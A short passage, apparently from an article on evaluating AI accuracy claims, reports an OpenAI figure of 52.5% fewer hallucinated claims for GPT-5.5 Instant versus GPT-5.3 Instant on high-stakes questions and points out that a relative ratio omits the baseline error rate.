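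A later OpenAI claim covers more specific subjects. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. A ratio of error rates like this doesn't give the baseline error rate that a user needs to interpret a flag.
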